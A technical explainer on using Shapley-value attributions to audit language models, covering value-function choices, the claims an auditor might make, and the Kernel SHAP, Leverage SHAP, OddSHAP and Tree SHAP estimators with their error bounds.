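# Shapley-value attributions as evidence in audits of large language models

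## What a Shapley attribution is and what an audit would ask of it

A Shapley attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, giving each input a positive or negative number as its share of the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies how groups produce a payoff and share it. Machine-learning researchers began using it in the 2010s to explain single predictions, such as a credit model's rejection of one applicant, and have since applied it to large language models. For these models, the inputs are pieces of a prompt, and the likely user is an auditor who has a prompt and an answer and wants to know which part of the prompt decided the answer.

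Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked language models to choose between two flights. Flight A cost $200 and took five hours, and Flight B cost $350 and took two hours. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave the answer "A" a probability of 0.438. Inserting four invisible characters after the question raised that probability to 0.531 and switched the more likely answer from B to A. Mohammadi then divided the credit for the original answer among 49 pieces of the prompt. The two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the total absolute credit. The largest share went to the letter "B" in the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B."

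An auditor could put that 11.2% in a report, but it is much less obvious what the auditor could justifiably conclude from it about the model. That depends on how the number was produced.

### From an answer to a score

A language model processes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A reply is sampled from these probabilities. Asking the same question again produces more samples but does not show what shaped the probabilities, so an attribution starts from the probabilities rather than from a sampled reply.

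Mohammadi takes the probabilities of "A" and "B", rescales them to sum to one, and computes the log-odds:

$$f(x) = \log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

The score is positive when "A" is more likely, negative when "B" is, and zero at even odds. The invisible characters moved it from about −0.25 to about 0.12. Log-odds are useful because contributions add on this scale, whereas probabilities bunch together near zero and one. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the log-odds about as far as going from 0.50 to 0.67. An auditor who splits up the probability instead will get different shares from the same model and prompt. If the answer is several paragraphs long, there is no pair of letters to compare, so the auditor has to choose another number to represent it, such as the probability of the whole text.

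### The rule and its axioms

Each input that can receive credit is a *player*. A *coalition* is a set of players that the auditor treats as present while treating all the others as absent. The *value function*, *v*, gives the model's score for each coalition. To define *v*, the auditor must choose which output to measure and what it means for a player to be absent.

If the players join one at a time, the score can change as each one arrives. A player's *Shapley value* is the average change when it joins, taken over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". One example there is a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose two people each hold a right glove and a third holds a left glove.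 The owner of the left glove completes a pair except when arriving first, and so gets two thirds of the dollar. Each of the others gets a sixth.

With *n* players forming the set *N*, the formula gives player *i* the value

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p(S)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad p(S) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum covers every coalition *S* that leaves *i* out, and *s* is the number of players in *S*. The term in brackets is the change in score when *i* joins. The weight *p(S)* is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order.

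Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the score with everyone present minus the score with no one present.
- **Symmetry.** Two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- **Dummy.** A player that never changes the score receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

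Much of the method's authority rests on this theorem. Efficiency and dummy are easy to justify in an audit. Additivity is harder to justify, but without it the Shapley value is no longer the only rule that satisfies the conditions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have called additivity mathematically convenient and less innocent than the other conditions.

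### Two words, worked through

A model that scores how favourable a text is might give the prompt "not good" a score of −2, with −1 for "not" alone, 3 for "good" alone and 0 when neither word is present. The two words are the players in the Shapley calculation, and they can be added in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when "not" joins | Change when "good" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −1 |
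| "good", then "not" | −5 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3 | 1 |

The values add up to −2, as efficiency requires. "Good" has a positive value even though it lowers the score of the full prompt. If the auditor deletes it, the score rises from −2 to −1.

The change in score when one player leaves the complete input is its *left-out effect*, computed as the full score minus the score without that player. For "good" it is −2 − (−1) = −1, opposite in sign to the Shapley value of +1. Both numbers are correct. They differ because the Shapley value also averages in the effect of "good" by itself, where it adds 3, even though the person who wrote the prompt never used the word that way. Mohammadi reports both numbers for every piece of a prompt, along with the effect of adding the piece alone to an otherwise empty prompt. All three are equal when the players do not interact. They differed in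 the flight question, where removing a single price or travel time moved the answer several times as much as that item's Shapley value.

The scores above can be broken down into −1 for "not", +3 for "good", and a further −4 that appears only when both words are present. The Shapley rule gives each word its own part and splits the −4 equally, so "not" gets −1 − 2 = −3 and "good" gets 3 − 2 = 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the proof that this rule is the only one satisfying the Shapley axioms, which uses the same kind of breakdown. Any game is a sum of simpler games, each of which has a fixed value when all the members of some group are present and zero otherwise. In each simpler game, the dummy axiom gives players outside the group zero, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split within it. Additivity then means that each player's total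 is the sum of its shares. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and nothing in the model makes half of the −4 belong to "good".

When two inputs play the same part and either would do, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a left-out effect of zero even though the answer needed one of them. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) uses this case to argue for the Shapley value, which gives the two inputs equal, nonzero shares. The paper also proves that left-out effects and Shapley values differ except in a degenerate case. The left-out effect takes less computation, however, because it needs only two runs of the model, while the exact Shapley value needs a score for every coalition.

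### What counts as absent

The scores in the "not good" example were given. In practice, someone has to decide what the model receives when a player is absent, since most models cannot run on an incomplete input. Three definitions dominate the literature. In each, *x* is the case being explained and *S* is the set of players present.

The *single-reference* value function replaces each absent input with its counterpart in a fixed reference input *r*, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ stands for the absent players. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, applied it to FinBERT, a language model for financial text whose sentiment scores run from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored about 0.94. Their reference, a bland sentence about a financial statement for the year, scored about −0.04. Of the difference, "strong" received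 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the phrase about the quarter −0.02. These attributions apply only to the difference between the two sentences' scores, and a different reference can change them entirely. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the reference is (1, 0).

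The *marginal* (or interventional) value function uses many references instead of one. It fills the absent inputs with values from data, regardless of the present inputs, and averages the scores: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The *conditional* (or observational) value function also averages scores, but it draws the absent inputs from their distribution given the present ones: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The two are equal if the inputs are statistically independent. Otherwise, an input can have zero attribution under one and nonzero attribution under the other.

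*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a clear example. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is the value of x1. In the data, x2 is always equal to x1, but it does not affect the output. Both inputs are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the case to explain is (1, 1).

| Inputs present | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
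| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit of x1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Credit of x2** | **0** | **0.25** |

The columns differ in the third row. Under the conditional rule, knowing that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Under the marginal rule, x1 remains a coin toss whatever x2 is. The conditional rule therefore gives half the credit to x2, which the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues conclude that nonzero conditional credit does not imply that the model depends on the input. They recommend the marginal rule on causal grounds, because the inputs cause the program's output and the right experiment therefore sets some of them by hand and lets the rest vary as usual.

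The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it constrains the value function and x2 does change the conditional score. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude more generally that the uniqueness theorem still leaves many Shapley values to choose from, one for each way of turning a model into a game. They also found the problem outside toy examples, in a linear model they trained to predict the progress of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but conditional attribution gave those seven nonzero credit. They warn that in a fairness review, such credit could make an analyst believe that a model uses a feature it does not.

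The marginal rule behaves better here, but it tests the model on unrealistic inputs. To score x1 alone, it pairs x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 half the time, a combination that never occurs in the data. This does not affect a model that ignores x2, but most models would be responding to an input unlike anything they saw in training. Kumar and colleagues argue that explanations then reflect how a model extrapolates to impossible cases, which has little to do with the case under audit. The problem is worse for text, because a prompt with most of its words blanked out barely resembles a real prompt.

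Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither rule is right in general. They call marginal credit true to the model and conditional credit true to the data. They simulated a drug response driven by 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that picked only some genes from each correlated group. Conditional credit identified more of the 40 because it also went to genes the model had not picked. They also trained a mortality model without body mass index and found that body mass index still received conditional credit because it correlated with inputs the model did use. Such credit could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using proxies for a forbidden characteristic, but it would be poor evidence that the model used the characteristic itself.

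Software often makes this choice for the user. Kernel SHAP, an estimator that works on any model, normally uses the marginal rule. Tree SHAP, a family of algorithms for decision trees, has a version for each rule.

### Four claims an auditor might make

Kumar and colleagues observe that no standard procedure exists for turning Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour. The statements that auditors would want to make mostly fall under four heads, and each is an *audit claim* in what follows:

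- **Reliance:** the model used this input in producing the answer.
- **Non-reliance:** the model did not use this input.
- **Ranking:** this input mattered more than that one.
- **Effect of a change:** if this input had been different, or missing, the score would have moved in this direction or by this amount.

An auditor needs different evidence to show that a model relies on an input than to show that it doesn't. With a marginal or single-reference value function, an input that the model never reads always gets exactly zero credit, so nonzero credit does point to some dependence, at least on the inputs that the auditor scored. But an input that the model does use can also get zero credit, because its effects can cancel out. If the score of "good" alone in the example above were 1 instead of 3, the word would add 1 when it comes first and subtract 1 when it comes last, so its Shapley value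 would be zero even though it changes the score both times. An auditor asked to confirm that a screening tool ignored an applicant's age would need to rule out that kind of cancellation.

Rankings depend on what the auditor is averaging. The Shapley value of "not" is three times that of "good" in size, but the order reverses when each word's effect is measured alone. Rankings also depend on the list of players. Kumar and colleagues derive the effect, under the conditional rule, of adding a redundant copy of one input. Suppose a model multiplies A by B, the two are independent and average zero, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Each gets half the credit. If C, a perfect copy of B, is added as a third player, their formulas give A two thirds and B and C a sixth each. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking proxy, two audits of what is effectively the same function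 could credit B with a half or a sixth, depending on whether C was included. A ranking also holds only for the case it came from. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes local values, which apply to one input, from global values, which do not depend on a particular input. A claim about how a system behaves in general would need global values.

Most people told that an input "drove" an answer probably take this to mean that changing the input would change the answer. Chen and colleagues offer some support for reading credits this way. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by credit, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they ranked features by marginal credit than by conditional credit. But this result was nearly guaranteed,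 because the log-odds are linear in the inputs. In such a model, an input's marginal credit is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting it lowers the log-odds.

Outside linear models, an input's credit may not show how changing that input would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single input whose score peaks when that input equals 1. A person at the peak receives a credit of +2 and might take this as a reason to increase the input, but changing it in either direction lowers the score. Mohammadi found something comparable in a language model. One sentence telling Gemma 4 12B that it was a consumer cut the probability of it choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half. That sentence received about 1% of the prompt's credit, although it had changed how the model responded to the rest of the prompt.

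### Four tests of the evidence

Whether an attribution can support one of these claims is a matter of four tests.

**The quantity has a definition.** An audit should specify the game it used: the players, the value function with any reference it uses, and the scale of the score. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions are meaningful only relative to such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The flight figure shows why the list of players matters even on its own. If all 49 pieces of the prompt had received equal credit, the four prices and times would still have held 8.2%, so their 11.2% is only three percentage points above an equal share.

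**Sampling error can be estimated.** Forty-nine players form 2<sup>49</sup> coalitions, more than 500 trillion, so Mohammadi estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. *Sampling error* is the difference between such an estimate and the exact Shapley value of the same game. Mohammadi reports standard errors for it and notes that they cover only the sampling of orders, not other questions or other models. In a smaller game, whose players were ten wording changes and one price change, 2,048 prompts covered every coalition, so the values were exact.

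**The quantity is relevant to the claim.** The credit of 0.25 for the ignored copy x2 is precisely defined, has no sampling error, and can be checked by hand. It is good evidence that x2 carries information about the output, but it is not evidence that the model reads x2.

**Another party can reproduce it.** Mohammadi used models with public weights, partly because their exact probabilities can be computed and will be the same years from now. Providers of closed models may return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none. An auditor then has to estimate the missing probabilities from repeated replies, which adds error. A provider can also change or withdraw a closed model within months. A second auditor could then recheck the arithmetic on the saved scores, but not the scores themselves.

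## How Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values

A prompt with 49 pieces, such as Mohammadi's flight question, has too many coalitions to score them all. Kernel SHAP scores a sample of hundreds or thousands, fits an additive formula to those scores by regression, and uses the formula's coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, and their SHAP software library made it one of the most popular estimators for models of any kind.

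### The regression, step by step

The additive formula predicts the score of a coalition *S* as

$$u(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

Each player adds a fixed amount β<sub>i</sub> whenever it is present, whoever else is there. Few models behave this way, so the formula will usually miss some scores, and the regression looks for the amounts that miss by the least. The procedure has five steps:

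1. Score the complete input and the empty one. The difference is the total that the credits must add up to.
2. Draw *m* other coalitions at random.
3. Score each of them with the chosen value function. A single reference takes one model call per coalition. The marginal value function takes one call per coalition for every reference, so 50 references mean 50 calls.
4. Find the β values that minimise the weighted sum of squared misses, while adding up to the total from step 1.
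5. Report β<sub>i</sub> as the estimated Shapley value of player *i*.

The weights in step 4 are the *Shapley kernel*, which gives the method its name. With *n* players, a coalition of size *s* has the weight

$$k(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

For four players, the weight is 3/(4·1·3) = 0.25 for a single player, 3/(6·2·2) = 0.125 for a pair, and 3/(4·3·1) = 0.25 for a group of three. Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly complete get the most weight. At sizes 0 and 4 the formula divides by zero, so Kernel SHAP treats the weight as infinite and makes the fit match those two scores exactly.

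With 49 players, a coalition of one piece has about 16 trillion times the weight of a coalition of 24. Kernel SHAP can handle this by drawing coalitions with probability proportional to *k(s)* and counting every draw equally in the fit. There are far more coalitions of middling size, which partly makes up for their tiny weights, but nearly a quarter of the draws would still keep just one of the 49 pieces or remove just one.

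### Why scoring every coalition gives the exact answer

The "not good" example is small enough to solve by hand. "Not" alone scored −1, "good" alone scored 3, and the full prompt scored −2. Both single-word coalitions have the same weight, so Kernel SHAP fits two numbers that add up to −2 and come as close as possible to −1 and 3. The best fit is the Shapley values, −3 for "not" and 1 for "good", which each miss the single-word score by 2.

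This works for any game. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a short proof of the result, which Charnes and colleagues had published in 1988. Solving the regression over all coalitions gives

$$\beta_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{n} + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \frac{k(s)}{n-1}\,\bigl(n\cdot\mathbb{1}[i \in S] - s\bigr)\,v(S)$$

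where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if *i* belongs to *S* and 0 otherwise. After some cancelling, the factor on *v(S)* is (*s*−1)!(*n*−*s*)!/*n*! when *S* contains *i*, and −*s*!(*n*−*s*−1)!/*n*! when it does not. The Shapley formula has the same two factors: it adds the score just after *i* joins and subtracts the score just before. The first term takes care of the complete and empty inputs.

Weights other than the kernel's generally give different attributions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of Kernel SHAP, compared the kernel with the exponential weights in LIME, an earlier method that also explains predictions with a local linear model. The choice of weights substantially changed how the fit divided nonlinear effects among the inputs.

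When the auditor scores only some of the coalitions, the factors no longer balance. If the auditor scores "not" but never "good", the fit gives "not" its exact score of −1 and the remaining −1 to "good". The Shapley value of "good" is +1, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The error is not visible in the output, because the credits still add up to −2. Kernel SHAP forces the credits to add up to the total in every run, however few coalitions the auditor scores, so this property (efficiency) is not evidence of accuracy.

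### Bias and variance

An estimator's *bias* is the gap between the exact value and the average of many runs, and its *variance* measures how widely the runs scatter around that average. Kernel SHAP's bias is hard to analyse because the random sample affects both the scores and the matrix the regression inverts. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built a second version that uses the exact matrix and is provably unbiased. They ran both versions on models of census income, bank marketing and German credit data, explaining 100 predictions from each dataset 100 times with 256 sampled coalitions.

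| Mean variance | Census | Bank | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased version | 0.0208 | 0.0125 | 0.2561 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired sampling | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |

Covert and Lee measured Kernel SHAP's bias on three datasets and found that it was zero to four decimal places on all of them. Removing the bias multiplied the variance by 20 or more, so they recommended the original version. They tested tree models on tabular data, so their variance figures are weak evidence of how much the estimates would vary for prompts.

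Covert and Lee proved that the variance of unbiased Kernel SHAP falls in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of sampled coalitions. For the original version, they could only observe that variance multiplied by sample size stayed roughly constant as the sample grew. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved this in *Shapley Values*, showing that for large samples Kernel SHAP's errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation falls as 1/√*m*. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many coalitions. When they ran a four-player game 1,000 times at each sample size, their formula predicted the spread of the estimates well from 256 draws upwards.

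Strictly speaking, Kernel SHAP is not an unbiased estimator of Shapley values. At any sample size, there is some chance that the sampled coalitions don't determine a unique solution, for instance because the same coalition was drawn every time. The estimator therefore has no expected value to compare with the exact Shapley value. With a reasonable sample size, this hardly matters.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

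The easiest improvement to Kernel SHAP is *paired sampling*. Whenever the software draws a coalition, it also scores the complement, which contains exactly the players the coalition leaves out. In the two-word example, "not" and "good" are complements, so a single pair gives the exact Shapley values. In Covert and Lee's tests, pairing cut the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of nine on average, ranging from about 2.5 to 14 across four datasets.

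Researchers used the trick for years before anyone could fully explain it. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, trace it to a property of the Shapley value itself. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and it contributes nothing to any player's Shapley value. If player *i* joins after a group *P* in one order, then in the reverse order *i* joins after everyone outside *P* ∪ {*i*}. The coalition grows from *P* to *P* ∪ {*i*} in the first order, and from the complement of *P* ∪ {*i*} to the complement of *P* in the second, so whatever *i* adds to the even part in one order, it takes away in the other. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and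 every order has a reverse, so these contributions average to zero.

In the two-word example, the even part of the single-word scores is their average, 1, and the odd parts are −2 and 2. If each word scored 10 points higher on its own, and the scores for the empty and full prompts stayed the same, the Shapley values would still be −3 and 1.

Without pairing, the regression uses part of its sample to fit chance variation in the even part, which adds error to the credits. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing splits the regression into two separate fits, one for each part. Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved the special case that paired Kernel SHAP is exact after *n* − 1 suitably different pairs if players interact only two at a time. For 49 prompt pieces, that would be 48 pairs, or 96 scores plus the two extremes.

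A language model is unlikely to be so simple. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a rival method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more players. It did very well on most of their tree models and much worse on DistilBERT, a small language model that they used to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Pairing also yields only one observation of the odd part for every two scores, so it could in principle do worse than the same number of independent draws, although it never did in their tests.

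### What Leverage SHAP guarantees

The results so far describe large samples, so an auditor can't use them to judge how accurate an estimate from a given number of coalitions will be. Musco and Witter's variant, *Leverage SHAP*, has a guarantee for finite samples. It first picks a coalition size, with all sizes from 1 to *n* − 1 equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size. This makes each coalition's chance of being drawn proportional to its leverage score, which measures how much one row of data can influence a regression. With 49 players, coalitions that keep or remove a single piece would make up about 4% of the draws, compared with 23% when sampling by the Kernel SHAP weights. The regression corrects for the changed probabilities, so it still estimates Shapley values.

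Let *L*(β) be the weighted sum of squared misses over all coalitions, including those that nobody scored. The exact Shapley values φ make *L* as small as the constraint allows. The theorem says that for any ε > 0 and any constant failure probability δ, an expected number of scores of order

$$n \log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}$$

is enough to produce an estimate that adds up to the right total and, with probability 1 − δ, satisfies

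$$L(\tilde\phi) \le (1+\epsilon)\, L(\phi)$$

So the guarantee is about the quality of the fit. To get from there to the credits, Musco and Witter derive a second bound:

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

Here γ compares the part of the coalition scores that the best additive formula fails to fit with the part it fits, after each player has received an equal share of the total. The more the players interact, the larger γ tends to be and the weaker the guarantee. On four small tabular datasets, the median γ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. An auditor would have to score every coalition to compute γ exactly, and those scores are enough to calculate the Shapley values without estimating them.

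If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.4, the squared error summed over all players is at most 4% of the sum of the squared credits. Suppose one piece of a prompt has a credit of 1 and the rest have credits near zero. Within this bound, a piece with no effect could still get an estimated credit of almost 0.2. That might be accurate enough to support a claim that the model relies on the dominant piece, but it would be little help in showing that the model doesn't rely on another piece, or in ranking the small ones.

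A proportional guarantee for every player would be better, but Musco and Witter show that computing one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. Their example is a game in which every coalition scores zero, except possibly one. To know whether the credits are zero, the auditor has to find out whether any coalition has a nonzero score. A model that reacts only to one exact combination of phrases would pose the same problem.

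The theorem also omits the constant in its expression for the number of scores, so an auditor can't use it to calculate how many scores an audit needs. It doesn't exactly cover the released software either, because the software fixes how many coalitions of each size it draws. Musco and Witter believe, but have not proved, that the guarantee still holds. In their experiments, the software had half the error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP on average.

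Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, used Leverage SHAP to audit language models that forecast past events. They split each model's rationale into separate claims, estimated each claim's Shapley value, and calculated what share of the total absolute credit went to claims that nobody could have known at the time. They describe the Leverage SHAP theorem as giving a (1+ε)-approximation to the Shapley values. A reader would probably take this to mean that the credits are accurate to within a factor of 1+ε, but the theorem guarantees that factor only for the fit.

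### OddSHAP

Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP both fit one number per player. Paired sampling removes the error from the even part of the value function, but interactions among three or more players also have an odd part, which still adds error. Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, *OddSHAP*, fits some of these interactions directly.

It describes the score as a sum of patterns, one for each group of players. A group's pattern is +1 when an even number of its members are present and −1 when an odd number are. Swapping a coalition for its complement flips the pattern if the group has an odd number of members and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The patterns for groups with an even number of members therefore belong to the even part, and the method can ignore them.

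That still leaves too many groups, since 49 players form 18,424 groups of three. OddSHAP fits a tree surrogate to the sampled scores and uses it to pick the odd-sized groups that seem to matter most, keeping about one regression variable for every ten scores. It then reruns the constrained regression with those groups included and divides each group's effect equally among its members. The result approaches the exact Shapley values as the sample approaches all coalitions, unlike the Shapley values of the surrogate alone.

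With 10,000 scores, OddSHAP's squared error was at least 6 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on every model tested, and 62 times smaller on one that classified cancer data. The gain for text should be read with caution because the DistilBERT test had only 14 tokens, and 10,000 is well over half of the 16,384 possible coalitions. With 1,440 scores, OddSHAP's error was about 40% lower than Leverage SHAP's, and another surrogate method's was lower still. The advantage disappears when there are few scores. With fewer than ten per player, or 490 for the flight question, OddSHAP returns the surrogate's Shapley values, including any errors in them.

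### Standard errors and confidence intervals

To judge how far off a particular estimate is, an auditor needs its standard error, which none of these averages provides. There are two practical ways to get it.

The simplest way to measure the sampling error of a Kernel SHAP estimate is to repeat it. An auditor might run Kernel SHAP 20 times with different random seeds, average the 20 credits for each player, and divide their standard deviation by √20 to get the standard error. The average plus or minus 2.09 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Each run must sample enough coalitions for the regression to have a stable solution. Covert and Lee avoid repeated runs by splitting one long run into batches of *m* coalitions, computing an estimate from each batch, and scaling the variance between these estimates down to the full sample.

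*Permutation sampling*, the method behind Mohammadi's figures, averages each player's changes over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The average over *k* orders is an unbiased estimate of the player's Shapley value, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √*k*. The auditor can also use pairing here, by averaging the player's changes in each order and its reverse and treating that average as one observation.

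Permutation sampling makes the standard error easier to get, but each draw requires more scores. Mayer and Wüthrich count two scores for a pair of coalitions and 2*n* for a pair of orders. In a ten-player game, permutation sampling had a smaller error than Kernel SHAP for the same number of draws, but a larger error for the same number of scores. When a prompt consists of blocks that don't affect one another, even a single order gives each block's total credit exactly, and only the division within the block is uncertain. Kernel SHAP lacks this property.

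Rankings need a standard error for the *difference* between two credits. Comparing two separate intervals to see whether they overlap is a poor substitute, because the errors are correlated. Suppose that a pilot run on a 49-piece prompt puts one piece at 0.12 and another at 0.10, and that the difference between their changes has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one order to the next. For the 95% interval around the difference to be narrower than the gap on each side, the auditor needs

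$$k \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 385 \text{ orders}$$

Each order takes 48 new scores, so about 385 orders with a single reference take about 18,500 model calls. Even with that many calls, if the true gap is 0.02, the new estimate is as likely to fall below it as above, and the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes 784 orders, or about 37,600 calls. If the true gap were 0.01, it would take around 150,000 calls. With the marginal value function and 50 references, each of these call counts is 50 times larger.

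Confirming a clear lead takes far fewer samples. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents two procedures that keep sampling until the top few ranks are correct with a chosen probability. In one example, the first 100 samples were enough to confirm marital status as the most important feature. Such procedures also address a problem in the calculation above, which treats the two pieces as if the auditor had chosen them in advance. The 49 pieces form 1,176 pairs, and an auditor who tests many of them at the 95% level should expect some false separations.

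Covert and Lee's looser stopping rule ends the run when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the difference between the highest and lowest credit. This is sensible for a chart of the main influences, but inputs whose credits differ by less than that threshold may still be in the wrong order.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval from either method covers only sampling error in one declared game. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the marginal and conditional attributions to x2, a copied feature the model does not use, differ even though both are exact, so more sampling would not reconcile them. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution.

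Uncertainty about the distribution of the reference inputs can matter as much as the choice of coalitions. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) calculates how much each feature's SHAP score could change as the assumed input distribution varies within plausible limits. With a 0.4% sample of housing data, the ranges for two leading features overlapped, so either might have ranked first. With a 6.4% sample, the ranges no longer overlapped, and proximity to the ocean ranked first under every distribution considered. An auditor who runs Kernel SHAP 20 times with the same 50 reference inputs would miss this uncertainty, because the runs differ only in which coalitions they evaluate.

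Scores that an auditor estimates from a closed model's replies are noisy. If the auditor collects fresh replies for every run, the scatter between runs will include that noise, and so will the interval. Reusing saved scores would repeat the same errors each time, and the interval's width could then shrink towards zero around a wrong number.

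## How Tree SHAP computes Shapley values and why it can disagree with Kernel SHAP

For decision trees, an algorithm can avoid Kernel SHAP's sampling error by reading the model itself instead of sampling its scores. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. Each answer leads to another test or to a *leaf*, which holds the output. Many models in finance and medicine add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees, built with software such as XGBoost.

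In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues presented Tree SHAP as a way to compute exact Shapley values for tree-based models in polynomial time, with no variation from run to run. They calculated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease model's predictions, and more than three years to measure the interactions between its inputs. But a Shapley value is exact only for a particular game, and the two variants of Tree SHAP use different games.

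### One small game per leaf

A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the example reaches it and zero otherwise. By additivity, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values in separate games, one per leaf. An input that isn't tested on the path to a leaf is a dummy player in that leaf's game. The game for a leaf six tests down therefore has at most six players that aren't dummies, even if the model has hundreds of inputs.

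Listing the coalitions would still be slow for deep trees, since a path with 30 different inputs has over a billion of them. The leaf games have a form that makes this unnecessary. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, write the game of one leaf, in the variant that uses training counts, as

$$v(S) = R \prod_{i \in S} q_i$$

*R* is the leaf's value times the share of training cases that reach it. Each player multiplies the score by a fixed factor *q<sub>i</sub>* when it joins. If the case being explained fails a test on input *i* along the path, the factor is zero. If it passes them all, the factor is 1 divided by the share of training cases that continue towards the leaf at those tests. The Shapley value of *i* in this game is

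$$\phi_i = R\,(q_i - 1) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - t + t\,q_j)\, dt$$

The integral replaces the average over orders. Suppose every player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and *i* arrives at time *t*. Each other player contributes its factor *q<sub>j</sub>* if it has already arrived, which has probability *t*, and 1 otherwise. The product of these expected factors is a polynomial in *t*, which a computer can integrate without enumerating every coalition.

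For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves each and depth *D*, the original algorithm takes on the order of *TLD*² steps to explain one prediction. A model with 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of six needs about 230,000 steps, up to a constant factor. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. In Wettenstein and colleagues' tests, the standard implementation took 52 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions from a model with 10,000 trees and 784 inputs.

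### The interventional variant

Interventional Tree SHAP uses the marginal value function, so it fills absent inputs from a set of reference cases. It takes the references one at a time and mixes each with the case being explained. To reach a given leaf, the mixture must pass every test on the path. An input must be present if only the explained case passes the path's tests on it, and absent if only the reference does. If both pass, it doesn't matter whether the input is present. If both fail on any input, no mixture can reach the leaf.

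Suppose a leaf with value *c* needs *a* particular inputs to be present and *b* others to be absent. An input that must be present changes the score only if it joins after the rest of its group and before anyone in the other group. Counting the orders in which this happens gives it a credit of

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!}$$

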